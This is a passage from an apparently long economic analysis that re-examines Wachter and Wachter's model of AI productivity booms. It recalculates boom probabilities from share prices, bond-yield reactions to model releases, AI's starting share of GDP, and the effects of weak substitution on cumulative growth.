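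The effect of faster research on the chance of a boom depends on the starting chance. If the rate of booms is proportional to the pace of research, doubling that pace would raise a yearly chance of 4 percent to about 8 percent, and research would have to go 17 times as fast to reach 50 percent. Doubling the pace would raise the 21 percent chance implied by the Metaculus forecasts to 37 percent.

Even very rapid progress in models is not itself a boom in Wachter and Wachter's sense. A better model makes AI capital more productive only if customers use it for work they value at more than its cost. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) makes this point about another of METR's measures, the length of the software tasks that models can complete half the time, which measures whether a task is technically feasible, not whether using AI for it is worth the money. Inside an AI company, much of the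 immediate benefit of a better model is faster research, which reaches customers only with a later model.

A faster pace also changes the growth rate of productivity, while a boom is a jump in its level. AI-sector productivity would have to grow by 64 percent a year for two years to match one boom, which multiplies it by 2.69. Some of the progress now visible may belong to the first boom, since little of that boom has appeared in national productivity data so far, in which case treating the same progress as a sign of the next boom would count it twice.

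Sales are closer to the model's definition of output. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the revenue of leading AI developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Customers evidently find the newer AI models much more useful. But these companies started small and have added a lot of computing power, and only sales growth beyond what this extra capital explains would count as higher productivity.

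Companies that build data centres probably learn about faster progress before the public does. Anthropic's orders for Amazon's chips, for example, depend on what it expects its next models to do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. If such signs already influenced the spending plans for 2026 and 2027, strong evidence that another boom is coming also suggests that each boom is smaller than 2.69. The transformative and singularity scenarios would then be more likely but bring less growth.

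## How likely is a boom in the long run, and what do financial markets say?

Wachter and Wachter lower the yearly chance of a boom from 50 percent to about 4 percent after the two-year window and keep it there permanently. They infer the lower figure from American share prices because technology firms' spending plans do not extend far enough ahead. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

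### From share prices to 4 percent

If a share's dividends grow at a constant rate g forever and investors require a return of r, its price P is

P = D / (r − g), so g = r − D/P

where D is the yearly dividend. Economists call this the Gordon growth formula. A $100 share that pays $1 a year gives its owner a return of 8 percent only if the dividend, and with it the price, grows by 7 percent a year.

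Wachter and Wachter apply the formula to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in four steps:

1. In May 2026 the index stood at about 94 times yearly dividends, which is a dividend yield of 1.06 percent.
2. Thirty-year Treasury bonds with protection against inflation (TIPS) yielded 2.7 percent. Adding an equity premium of 5 percent, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, gives 7.7 percent. Wachter and Wachter round this to 8.
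3. Subtracting 1.06 from 8 leaves growth of about 7 percent a year above inflation.
4. In the model, AI-sector productivity grows only through booms, each of which adds 169 percent. Expected growth is therefore p* × 1.69, and setting this equal to 0.07 gives p* = 0.041.

A 4 percent chance of a boom each year means one boom every 25 years on average, with a 44 percent chance of none in a given 20-year period. The equity premium, which makes up most of r, is an assumption, while the dividend yield and the bond yield are publicly available.

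### Other sources of dividend growth

The fourth step attributes all the growth that investors expect from the stock market to booms in the AI sector, but companies' dividends would also grow in an economy without AI. Wachter and Wachter omit this ordinary growth from the productivity equation for convenience, then include it at 2.5 percent when they calculate interest rates. Adding that 2.5 percent to the growth from booms would give an all-AI economy long-run growth of more than 9 percent a year, well above the 7 percent they infer from share prices. The fourth step should therefore subtract ordinary growth from the 7 percent before attributing the rest to booms.

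Share buybacks are a second problem. When a company buys back its own shares, each remaining share receives a larger part of the total dividend, so dividends per share can grow by 7 percent a year while total dividends grow more slowly. The model's input should be the growth of total payments to shareholders, meaning dividends plus buybacks, minus any money companies raise by issuing new shares.

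The table shows how much these choices matter. All rows except the first are new calculations using the unrounded discount rate of 7.7 percent. The buyback figure of 1.5 percent of market value a year is an illustrative assumption.

| Calculation | Growth left for booms to explain | Long-run boom probability | Average years between booms |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 7 percent | 4.1 percent | 24 |
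| Discount rate not rounded up | 6.6 percent | 3.9 percent | 25 |
| Ordinary growth of 2 percent taken out | 4.6 percent | 2.7 percent | 36 |
| Ordinary growth of 2.5 percent taken out | 4.1 percent | 2.4 percent | 41 |
| Buybacks of 1.5 percent counted as payouts | 5.1 percent | 3.0 percent | 33 |
| Equity premium of 4 percent | 5.6 percent | 3.3 percent | 30 |
| Equity premium of 6 percent | 7.6 percent | 4.5 percent | 22 |
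| Ordinary growth of 2.5 percent taken out, buybacks counted | 2.6 percent | 1.6 percent | 64 |
| The same, with an equity premium of 4 percent | 1.6 percent | 1.0 percent | 103 |

No single change cuts the probability by more than about 40 percent, but together they can cut it by three quarters. Taking out ordinary growth and counting buybacks both correct the method itself, so a probability between 1 and 3 percent seems easier to defend than 4 percent.

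Even that may attribute too much to AI. Suppose dividends outside the AI sector grow by 2.5 percent a year and investors require a 7.7 percent return on all shares. Companies outside the sector would then have a dividend yield of 5.2 percent. Since the whole market yields only 1.06 percent, they could account for at most a fifth of its value, or about half if buybacks count. But the S&P 500 also contains banks, drug makers and retailers. Investors probably expect dividends at many of these companies to grow faster than 2.5 percent, or accept a return below 7.7 percent, for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI booms. The calculation would imply frequent booms whenever shares were expensive, whatever the reason.

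Share prices also cannot be used to estimate separately how often booms happen and how large they are, because only the product of the two enters the formula. As the previous section showed, the boom size falls to 1.89 if firms were already building for a 50 percent chance of another boom. With booms of that size, growth of 6.6 percent would require a boom probability of 7.5 percent instead of 3.9 percent.

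As a check, Wachter and Wachter calculate what AI companies should be worth relative to their earnings if p* is 4 percent. With a required return of 15 percent, they get a price of about 14 times earnings, which they describe in their slides as consistent with large technology companies. That is slightly below the paper's plausible range of 15 to 35. A required return of 10 percent raises the ratio to 34, near the top of the range. The check therefore depends heavily on the required return, which is as uncertain as the equity premium.

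### What growth of 7 percent means

In their abstract, Wachter and Wachter put long-term annual growth at approximately 7 percent "in expectation". They took this rate from the stock market and divided it by 1.69 to get p*, so multiplying p* by 1.69 gives the same rate back, as 6.8 percent after rounding. The 7 percent figure is therefore not separate evidence that AI will produce rapid growth.

The 7 percent is also an average over very different futures, because all the growth comes in rare jumps. The expected number of booms over 25 years is one, which would multiply the AI sector's productivity by 2.69. But the average across all possible 25-year paths is a factor of 5.1, because a few paths with three or more booms raise the average. There is a 36 percent chance of no boom in that time.

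Over a very long period, almost any path averages close to 4 booms per century. Productivity then grows by p* × ξ = 0.04 × 0.99, or about 4 percent a year, which is the rate people in this economy would eventually observe. The 6.8 percent figure is the growth rate of average productivity across many imagined economies, a few of which become enormously rich and raise the average.

Both rates apply to the AI sector, and the whole economy approaches them only as the AI share nears 100 percent. In the moderate scenario, the AI share is 8 percent after the window, so booms at first add an average of about 0.5 percentage points a year to GDP growth. If the two sectors otherwise grew equally fast, the share would pass 90 percent only after five more booms, or about 125 years at one boom every 25 years.

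### Interest rates and the equity premium

In the model so far, investors supply any amount of money at a fixed return. To see how booms might change that return, Wachter and Wachter use a second, simpler model. It has one representative household, whose consumption normally grows by 2.5 percent a year. Each year there is a 3.6 percent chance of a disaster that cuts consumption by about 14 percent, and a 4 percent chance of a boom that raises it.

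Booms affect the safe interest rate in two ways. People who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now, which pushes the rate up. Uncertainty about the future makes people save more as a precaution, which holds the rate down. The relative size of these effects depends on risk aversion, a number that measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to a person as their consumption rises. At a risk aversion of 3, an extra dollar is worth about 25 percent less to a person whose consumption is 10 percent higher.

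Booms also make shares riskier in this model, because shares do best when people are already rich and need the money least. Investors therefore demand a higher average return. The increase in the equity premium is roughly

boom probability × rise in consumption × fall in the value of an extra dollar

If AI makes up the entire economy, a boom raises consumption by 93 percent in the calculation, and an extra dollar loses 86 percent of its value. The formula then gives 0.04 × 0.93 × 0.86, or 3.2 percentage points. The table gives the exact results for a risk aversion of 3.

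| | Rise in consumption in a boom | Safe interest rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 3.63 percent | 0.39 percent |
| Moderate | 5 percent | 3.81 percent | 0.42 percent |
| Transformative | 13 percent | 4.00 percent | 0.55 percent |
| Singularity | 29 percent | 4.18 percent | 1.00 percent |
| AI is the whole economy | 93 percent | 4.16 percent | 3.53 percent |

The abstract's rise of about 3 percentage points in the equity premium comes from the last row, which describes a state the economy might take a century to approach. With the AI shares in the three scenarios, the premium rises by only 0.03 to 0.6 points. The abstract's half-point increase in the safe rate is also at the upper end, since the moderate scenario gives less than 0.2 points.

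Wachter and Wachter think both sets of results understate the long-run effect, because consumption would keep rising for some time after each boom as firms added capital. The results also depend on risk aversion. If AI is the whole economy, booms raise the safe rate by almost 2 percentage points at a risk aversion of 1, but by less than 0.1 percentage points at a risk aversion of 6.

This second model fits poorly with the derivation of p*. Its equity premium without AI is 0.39 percent, while the Gordon formula used 5 percent. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that most rigorous models of risk and return fail in some respect. The ratio of stock market value to consumption is also 49.5 in every row of the table, because higher required returns exactly cancel the benefit of faster growth. In such an economy, a high valuation alone would provide no information about future booms. If booms raised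 the premium by 3 points, the Gordon calculation would need a premium of 8 percent, and p* would rise to 5.7 percent.

### Real interest rates as a signal

Bonds avoid one of these difficulties, since their payments do not depend on company profits. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed using long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, to forecast the arrival of AI that either raises world growth above 30 percent a year or kills everyone. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer later or to die before they can spend their savings. Either expectation should therefore reduce saving and push interest rates up.

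To test the link between real interest rates and growth, Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds with later GDP growth in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They also used professional forecasts of inflation from 89 countries over about 30 years to calculate real rates on ordinary bonds. In both datasets, higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. But the periods in the four-country comparison overlap heavily, and none of the countries came close to 30 percent growth.

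In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

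Low interest rates are good evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth, but much weaker evidence against a small chance of it. If investors saw a 10 percent chance that AI would make a 30-year bond's payment worthless to them by the time it matured, through either abundance or extinction, the bond would lose 10 percent of its value. That would raise its yield by only 0.35 percentage points a year, which other influences on interest rates could easily hide.

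A long-run boom is even harder to detect. In Wachter and Wachter's second model, raising p* from 4 to 5 percent would raise the safe rate by only 0.05 to 0.14 percentage points at a risk aversion of 3. The observed yield of 2.7 percent is almost one percentage point below the model's rate without AI, so the level of rates is not enough to tell which value of p* in the sensitivity table is right.

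### Bond yields around model releases

Measuring how yields change when news arrives removes some of the other influences on them. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around major AI model releases in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). Their July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

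Other news also moves bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of releases in each year, and checked how often yields changed as much around those dates. The probability of a change that large by chance was about 4 percent for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, after they adjusted for having tested many bonds. For 30 days on either side, it was 13 percent. A second test, which shifted the yield data in time but not the release dates, gave weaker evidence, with probabilities of 8 and 15 percent.

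The pattern is clearer when good AI news is separated from bad. Forecasters on Metaculus moved their median date for general AI closer at the time of 17 of the releases and further away at the time of the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases with good news. The probability of falls this large occurring by chance was 0.7 percent in the shorter window and 4 percent in the longer one. The falls did not depend on any single release, and they remained statistically significant for longer-term bonds after controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

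This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts. It also conflicts with Wachter and Wachter's second model, in which a higher boom probability raises the safe rate at every level of risk aversion. Taken literally, a standard model with a single representative investor implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in expected growth adds up to 1.47 points, more than half of ordinary US growth. It is hard to believe that investors became so much more pessimistic mainly because AI was improving faster than expected, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

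One reason yields could fall during a boom is that different people own shares and bonds. Caleb Maresca of New York University has a model in which AI shifts wealth towards investors in risky assets, while buyers of safe bonds may become poorer. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in this model rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe rate falls to near zero and the equity premium rises from 6 percent to more than 20. If that is right, yields can fall even in an enormous boom. Caballero's savings mechanism could also lower yields, since AI gains go to wealthy people who save much of them.

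Another explanation is that faster growth would make US debt easier to repay and Treasury bonds safer. Hanno Lustig, with Kung and Paron, argues in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that falling yields therefore need not mean investors expect slower growth. Wachter and Wachter estimate that two extra percentage points of growth a year would cut US debt from about 120 percent of GDP to 65 percent over 30 years, and that the lower default risk could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of a rise in interest rates. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

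Who receives the gains from AI may matter more. Andrews and Farboodi report that Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Open models may spread the gains more widely, but the study alone does not show that this is why yields rose.

The release studies have two further limits as evidence on the long-run probability of a boom. They measure changes in beliefs, so they cannot be used to tell whether investors started from a yearly chance of 1 percent or 4 percent. They also combine changes in beliefs about the near future with changes in beliefs about the distant future. If investors had changed their minds only about growth after 2030, yields on long-term bonds should have moved the most. But around the releases with good news, inflation-protected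 yields fell most at short maturities. Investors seem to react to AI progress, but their reaction does not appear to be mainly about booms in the distant future.

### AI shares as insurance

High share prices can also reflect investors' fear that AI will make them poorer. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, describes an economy in which a sudden advance in AI makes society richer but the typical investor poorer. In the main example, the advance raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it, which leaves that household consuming 25 percent less. Much of the gain goes to founders and early investors, whose stakes ordinary people cannot buy. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, and AI agents wrote most of the paper from his specification.

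Listed AI companies offer partial protection. After the advance, total dividends are larger and these companies' share of them rises from 15 to 32 percent, so their dividends are 3.2 times as high. Other companies' dividends are only 1.2 times as high. Chen sets risk aversion at 4, which makes an extra dollar about three times as valuable to the poorer household. Investors therefore pay a high price for AI shares even if they think the advance is unlikely.

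| Yearly chance of the advance | Price of AI shares (times dividends) | Price of other shares (times dividends) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 percent | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1 percent | 26.5 | 13.3 |

These figures leave out the risk of extinction, which matters because AI shares are worthless as insurance to investors who do not survive. If the yearly chance of such an advance were 1 percent and one in five advances killed everyone, AI shares would cost 20.5 times dividends.

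Chen chose these numbers as illustrations and did not estimate the probability from data. The resulting share prices are also far below actual ones. The S&P 500 trades at 94 times dividends, and even the AI shares trade at less than a third of that multiple. Chen compares the gap between the two kinds of shares with the gap between the technology-heavy NASDAQ index and the S&P 500. The NASDAQ has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but part of that difference comes from faster earnings growth, and the S&P 500 contains many of the same technology companies.

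Still, the paper notes that the 4 percent estimate depends on whether a boom makes investors richer or poorer. In Wachter and Wachter's second model, a boom makes investors richer, so they demand a higher return on shares that profit from it. In Chen's model, investors become poorer in a boom and accept a lower return on those shares because they provide insurance against the loss. If investors hold AI shares partly as insurance, an equity premium of 5 percent is too high for those shares. Lowering the premium for the whole market to 3 percent would reduce p* from 3.9 to 2.7 percent, even before taking out ordinary growth or counting buybacks.

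A decade without a boom after 2030 would be only weak evidence that p* is 1 percent rather than 4 percent. Such a decade has a probability of 90 percent if p* is 1 percent and 66 percent if it is 4 percent.

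## How much cumulative growth follows, and why does AI's starting share matter?

A boom that multiplies AI-sector productivity by 2.69 raises GDP by about 5 percent if the sector starts at 3 percent of the economy, and by about 50 percent if it starts at 30 percent. The national accounts have no AI sector, so Wachter and Wachter work out the starting share from investment.

### From a share of investment to a share of output

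US private fixed investment was about $4,700 billion in 2022, of which the five technology firms accounted for $155 billion, or 3.3 percent. In the model, all investment replaces depreciated capital, so dividing a sector's investment by its depreciation rate, δ, gives its capital stock, K. Each dollar of capital earns its yearly cost, r + δ, and these earnings are one third of output, so a sector's output is 3 × (r + δ) × K.

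| | AI sector | Rest of the economy | AI share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment ($bn a year) | 155 | 4,545 | 3.3 percent |
| Depreciation rate | 25 percent | 7 percent | |
| Capital ($bn) | 620 | 64,929 | 0.9 percent |
| Required return | 15 percent | 5 percent | |
| Output per dollar of capital | $1.20 | $0.36 | |
| Output ($bn a year) | 744 | 23,374 | 3.1 percent |

AI capital wears out 3.6 times as fast as other capital, so a given amount of investment maintains a much smaller stock. But each dollar of it has to earn 40 cents a year instead of 12, and so produces 3.3 times as much. The two effects nearly cancel, which is why the output share ends up close to the investment share. In symbols, with a for the AI sector and n for the rest,

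Ya / Yn = (Ia / In) × (1 + ra/δa) / (1 + rn/δn) = 0.0341 × 1.60 / 1.71 = 0.032

The two outputs add up to $24.1 trillion, about 5 percent less than actual GDP in 2022.

The required return does not affect the calculated boom size, but it does affect AI's starting share of GDP. The share would be 2.7 percent if AI investors required a 10 percent return and 3.8 percent if they required 25 percent. If a fifth of the five firms' investment went to other countries, the American AI sector would start at 2.5 percent of GDP. Wachter and Wachter are not entirely consistent about the starting share. When they compare their model with Dario Amodei's forecasts, they put the sector's output before the boom at $870 billion, which would be 3.6 percent of GDP.

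### The growth rule

Putting desired capital into the production function gives a sector's output once firms have all the equipment they want:

Y = z × (α × Ω(p) / (r + δ))^(α/(1−α))

Before the first boom, firms expect no booms and Ω is 1. After n booms of size B, counting the first, productivity is B^n times as high and firms expect further booms with the long-run probability p*. The required return, the depreciation rate and the starting productivity all cancel, so AI output has grown by a factor of

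M = B^n × Ω(p*)^(α/(1−α))

If the sector started at a share s of GDP and the rest of the economy has not changed, then

cumulative growth from AI = s × (M − 1)

AI share afterwards = s × M / (1 + s × (M − 1))

The long-run chance of a boom leads firms to keep a small amount of spare equipment, which raises AI output by only 1.9 percent. This is because Ω(0.04) is 1.037 and, with a capital share of one third, the exponent on Ω is one half.

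| Scenario | Booms, including the first | AI output multiplied by | AI output ($bn a year) | Cumulative growth from AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1 | 2.74 | 2,039 | 5.4 percent | 8.0 percent |
| Transformative | 2 | 7.38 | 5,488 | 19.7 percent | 19.0 percent |
| Singularity | 3 | 19.85 | 14,771 | 58.2 percent | 38.7 percent |

The growth rates and AI shares match the published ones. The first boom adds 5 percentage points to GDP, the second adds 14 and the third adds 38, because each boom multiplies a larger AI sector.

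Wachter and Wachter date these gains to 2030, but the rule gives the level GDP reaches after firms have caught up, which takes longer. Suppose firms own $1,669 billion of AI capital in 2028 and close a third of the gap each year. With booms in both 2029 and 2030, GDP in 2030 is about 39 percent above its pre-boom level, and the rest of the 58 percent comes later. This may explain why the paper reports growth in the singularity scenario of about 40 percentage points in its introduction but 58 in its abstract and tables. In the moderate scenario, the 2030 gain of 6.3 percent is slightly above the level the rule gives, because firms still own equipment they bought for a boom that did not come.

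The paper also divides the totals by seven to get yearly averages, which gives 8.3 percentage points a year for the singularity scenario. The compound rate that produces 58 percent growth in seven years is lower, at 6.8 percent a year.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their published values. Every row after the first is a new calculation. The last column is also new, and adds a boom that the paper's two-year window does not allow.

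| Change | Moderate | Transformative | Singularity | Three further booms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 percent | 20 percent | 58 percent | 162 percent |
| Boom size of 2.0 | 3.2 percent | 9 percent | 22 percent | 47 percent |
| Boom size of 3.49 | 8.0 percent | 35 percent | 131 percent | 466 percent |
| Starting share of 2 percent | 3.5 percent | 13 percent | 38 percent | 105 percent |
| Starting share of 4 percent | 7.0 percent | 26 percent | 75 percent | 210 percent |
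| Long-run boom probability of 1 percent | 5.3 percent | 19 percent | 57 percent | 159 percent |

Doubling AI's starting share of the economy doubles cumulative growth in every scenario. Boom size compounds, so increasing it has a stronger effect when there are more booms. Raising it from 2.0 to 3.49 multiplies growth by 2.5 in the moderate scenario and by 6 in the singularity scenario. The long-run boom probability, which is hard to infer from share prices, barely affects these results.

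Some corrections change two inputs at once. Lowering AI depreciation from 25 to 15 percent a year raises the starting share to 3.8 percent but reduces the boom size to 2.22. Wachter and Wachter's main alternative calculation raises only the starting share and gives growth of 6.7, 24.4 and 72.2 percent. With both changes, growth is about 5, 15 and 39 percent, so the correction lowers the singularity result by a third instead of raising it by a quarter, as in the paper.

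### If half of the 2022 spending was not for AI

The five firms' 2022 investment included warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this and refer readers to an appendix for the effect on their results, but that part of the appendix covers depreciation rates and capital stocks, and they don't test the split between AI and other investment there.

Suppose only half of the $155 billion was for AI, and the firms went on spending the other $77.5 billion a year on other things. AI spending from 2024 to 2027 is then $2,142 billion instead of $2,452 billion, and the initial AI capital stock is $310 billion. The formula for the boom size gives

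B = (2,142 / 310 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 4.38

When the AI sector starts at only 1.5 percent of GDP, cumulative growth is still about 5 percent in the moderate scenario, but it rises from 20 to about 29 percent in the transformative scenario and from 58 to about 130 percent in the singularity scenario.

The moderate result hardly moves because it depends on how much capital firms add, whatever they started with. Rearranging the formula for the boom size, with I₀ for yearly AI investment before the boom, gives

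K₀ × (B − 1) = (C − 4 × I₀) / (1 + 3δ) = 1,832 / 1.75 = $1,047 billion

Subtracting the same amount from every year leaves the $1,832 billion of extra spending unchanged. The additional capital produces $1.20 per dollar, or $1,256 billion a year, which is 5.2 percent of GDP. The allowance for later booms accounts for the small remainder. So the moderate scenario follows fairly directly from the spending data, as long as the firms are right about their returns.

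The other two scenarios also assume that the next boom will multiply productivity by the same factor as the first. The less AI there was in 2022, the larger that factor has to be, and the model then applies it again to a sector that has already grown. If only a quarter of the 2022 spending was for AI, the boom size is 7.75. Growth in the singularity scenario is then about 360 percent, even with the long-run boom probability lowered to keep expected growth at 7 percent a year. A smaller AI sector at the start thus leads to a much larger economy at the end, which is odd. Young industries often grow by a large factor because they start from very little, and that is a poor reason to expect the same factor next time. If each later boom instead added as many dollars of output as the first, growth would be about 11 percent in the transformative scenario and 16 percent in the singularity scenario,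 regardless of how much of the 2022 spending was for AI.

An independent estimate suggests that the AI part of the sector was small. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) start from the electricity that American AI data centres use, convert it into operating hours for each type of chip, and value those hours at rental prices. They then add a margin for AI services and subtract power and labour costs. By this measure, which they call AI GDP, the total was $42 billion in 2023 and $251 billion in 2025. The 2023 figure is about 0.15 percent of US GDP, a twentieth of Wachter and Wachter's starting share.

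Korinek and McKelvey count only AI computing in the United States, while the $744 billion is the model's estimate of what all of the five firms' capital should produce worldwide. Korinek and McKelvey also had little data on AI companies' margins and assumed that half of all computing goes to training. Still, their estimate makes it unlikely that all of the 2022 spending was for AI. The two-year increase of $209 billion is about 0.7 percent of GDP, compared with the 5 percent that the first boom should eventually add.

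### Paths to 2050

After the window, the model still has a 4 percent chance of a boom each year. Wachter and Wachter simulate 10,000 paths from each scenario and let firms adjust their capital immediately. In the moderate scenario, cumulative growth from AI by 2050 averages about 30 percent, ranging from 5 percent at the 10th percentile to 58 percent at the 90th, and AI produces about 20 percent of output on average. In the singularity scenario, growth averages 231 percent, ranging from 58 to 440 percent between the same percentiles, and AI produces 57 percent of output on average.

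The same values recur at the ends of these ranges because only a few outcomes are possible. Each path has a whole number of booms, and the growth rule determines the result from that number. The table shows these results for the moderate scenario over 20 years.

| Booms after the window | Probability | Cumulative growth from AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 percent | 5 percent |
| 1 | 37 percent | 20 percent |
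| 2 | 15 percent | 58 percent |
| 3 | 4 percent | 162 percent |
| 4 or more | 1 percent | 440 percent or more |

The most common outcome is no boom, with growth of 5 percent. The median path has one boom and growth of 20 percent. The average is higher, at about 28 percent by this calculation, because growth can't fall below 5 percent but can rise to several hundred percent. Only about 4 percent of paths have three or more booms, but they contribute more than a third of the average. Growth will therefore probably be lower than the 30 percent figure, even if every assumption in the model is correct.

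Unlike the results for 2030, these depend heavily on the long-run boom probability. Subtracting ordinary growth and counting share buybacks lowered that probability to between 1 and 3 percent. At 2 percent, two thirds of the paths have no further boom, and cumulative growth by 2050 averages 13 percent in the moderate scenario and about 115 percent in the singularity scenario.

The paper's introduction again gives lower figures for the singularity scenario than the later section does, with an average of 200 percent and a 90th percentile of about 400. Slow construction cannot explain this difference, since capital adjusts immediately in the simulations. The rule gives an average of about 224 percent and a 90th percentile of 440, which supports the later section's figures.

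Growth in AI-sector productivity is also easy to confuse with GDP growth at these horizons. On the June call with The Capitol Forum, Jessica Wachter spoke of "seven times GDP" after 30 years. In the paper, 7.2 is the average multiple by which AI-sector productivity rises over the 30 years after 2030. Because the sector starts small, the same booms would raise GDP less, to an average of 1.6 times its pre-boom level in the moderate scenario and 5.3 times in the singularity scenario, excluding ordinary growth.

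### Cheaper inputs and spillovers

The growth rule holds the output of all other firms constant, so it leaves out two kinds of benefit that would raise growth.

Technology firms' spending reflects only the revenue they expect to collect, so it leaves out what customers gain when AI services become cheaper. Suppose the firms' output sells for $2,002 billion a year after the boom, up from $744 billion, but the price of each service has halved. Customers then save $372 billion a year on the services they were already buying, a gain worth another 1.5 percent of GDP that isn't counted in the firms' revenue.

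The other is a true spillover, where firms outside the sector become more productive in ways they do not pay for, such as by copying a competitor's better way of organising work around AI. Even a small spillover would matter, because these firms produce 97 percent of GDP. A 1 percent rise in their output would add as much to GDP as a 31 percent rise in AI output, and a 5.5 percent rise would add as much as the entire first boom.

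Jessica Wachter accepts that this omission makes the estimates too low, but the paper argues that the boundaries between sectors are arbitrary, so readers should think of the growing AI sector as already including the technology's spread. It compares this to electricity, which took about 40 years to spread from power companies to factories and services. This interpretation doesn't fit the calculation well, because the boom size and the starting share both come from the capital spending of five firms.

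### Falling prices and weak substitution

A small improvement in AI productivity raises GDP by the size of the improvement times the AI sector's sales as a share of GDP. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) derives this result for a stage at which AI is replacing workers. AI's share starts at 3 percent, so a 1 percent rise in AI productivity initially raises GDP by about 0.03 percent. For a large improvement, the gain depends on how the share changes as AI improves. In Wachter and Wachter's model, it climbs from 3 to 39 percent because the price of AI output stays the same however much is produced.

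Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the actual price of AI output of a given quality drops by about 94 percent a year, so a dollar buys 16 times as much as it did a year earlier. Their quality-adjusted measure of AI GDP rose 744-fold between 2023 and 2025, but its dollar value rose only sixfold. They compare this with semiconductors, which remained a modest share of GDP through decades of enormous improvement because each generation of chips delivered the same performance at a much lower price.

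Falling prices have opposite effects on the estimates for the first boom and for later ones. The estimate for the first boom already accounts for them, because firms decide how much to build based on the revenue they expect, so the only additional effect of lower prices is that customers gain too. But a later boom of the same technical size would bring in less revenue if buyers already had most of the AI services they wanted, and the growth rule would then exaggerate its effect.

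How much it exaggerates depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how readily buyers switch between two things when their relative price changes. If X is AI output relative to its starting level and other output stays constant, a standard formula for GDP relative to its starting level is

GDP = (s × X^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

The growth rule adds AI output to everything else at a fixed price, which amounts to assuming unlimited substitution between them. The table keeps the same increases in AI output and changes only the elasticity of substitution. Its lower three rows are new calculations, which use the formula's limit, X^s, when the elasticity is exactly 1.

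| Elasticity of substitution | Moderate | Transformative | Singularity | AI share in the singularity scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (as published) | 5.4 percent | 20 percent | 58 percent | 39 percent |
| 2 | 4.1 percent | 11 percent | 22 percent | 12 percent |
| 1 | 3.2 percent | 6 percent | 10 percent | 3 percent |
| 0.5 | 2.0 percent | 3 percent | 3 percent | 0.2 percent |

If the elasticity of substitution between AI and the rest of the economy is below 1, AI's share of the economy shrinks as AI output grows. At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite AI output would raise GDP by only 3.2 percent, because production would still need everything that AI does not supply.

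In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, and they set it at 0.3. They describe production as a chain of tasks that all have to be done, so the scarcest task, or weakest link, limits total output. Part of their evidence comes from the history of computers, whose share of US business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent even though computing power had grown enormously. Jones (2026) gives an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* of a computer that inverts a matrix almost instantly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Large gains have to wait until machines can do nearly all the tasks in the chain.

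The firms' investment, however, suggests an elasticity above 1. With an elasticity of 1, the first boom would raise AI revenue by only about 3 percent. Because desired capital is proportional to revenue, firms would then want about 3 percent more capital, but they are building as if they wanted 169 percent more. They must expect AI to take over work that customers now pay someone else to do.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, different tasks are poor substitutes for one another, but a machine can fully replace a person within a single task. AI's share of income can therefore grow while it spreads to new tasks, even as the tasks it already does become cheap. Korinek and McKelvey similarly expect that once AI competes mainly with human workers instead of with last year's AI, its prices may fall more slowly or even rise, and more of its growth will show up in GDP.

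Weak substitution is therefore a bigger problem for the later booms than for the first, since the remaining tasks are likely to be the ones AI does badly. Wachter and Wachter mention this possibility and say that their uncertainty about further booms accounts for it. But that uncertainty affects only the probability of the singularity scenario, not the growth rate within it. With an elasticity of 2, growth in that scenario would be 22 percent instead of 58 percent, even if both booms arrived.

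## When would GDP double?

For AI alone to double GDP, the AI sector would have to add as much output as the whole economy produced before the first boom. In the model, the sector started at $744 billion a year and the whole economy at $24,118 billion, so AI output would have to reach $24,862 billion, about 33 times its starting level. None of the three scenarios reaches that level by 2030, when AI output is $14,771 billion even in the singularity scenario. The doubling dates, waiting times and odds that follow are new calculations using the published formulas.

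### Doubling through AI alone

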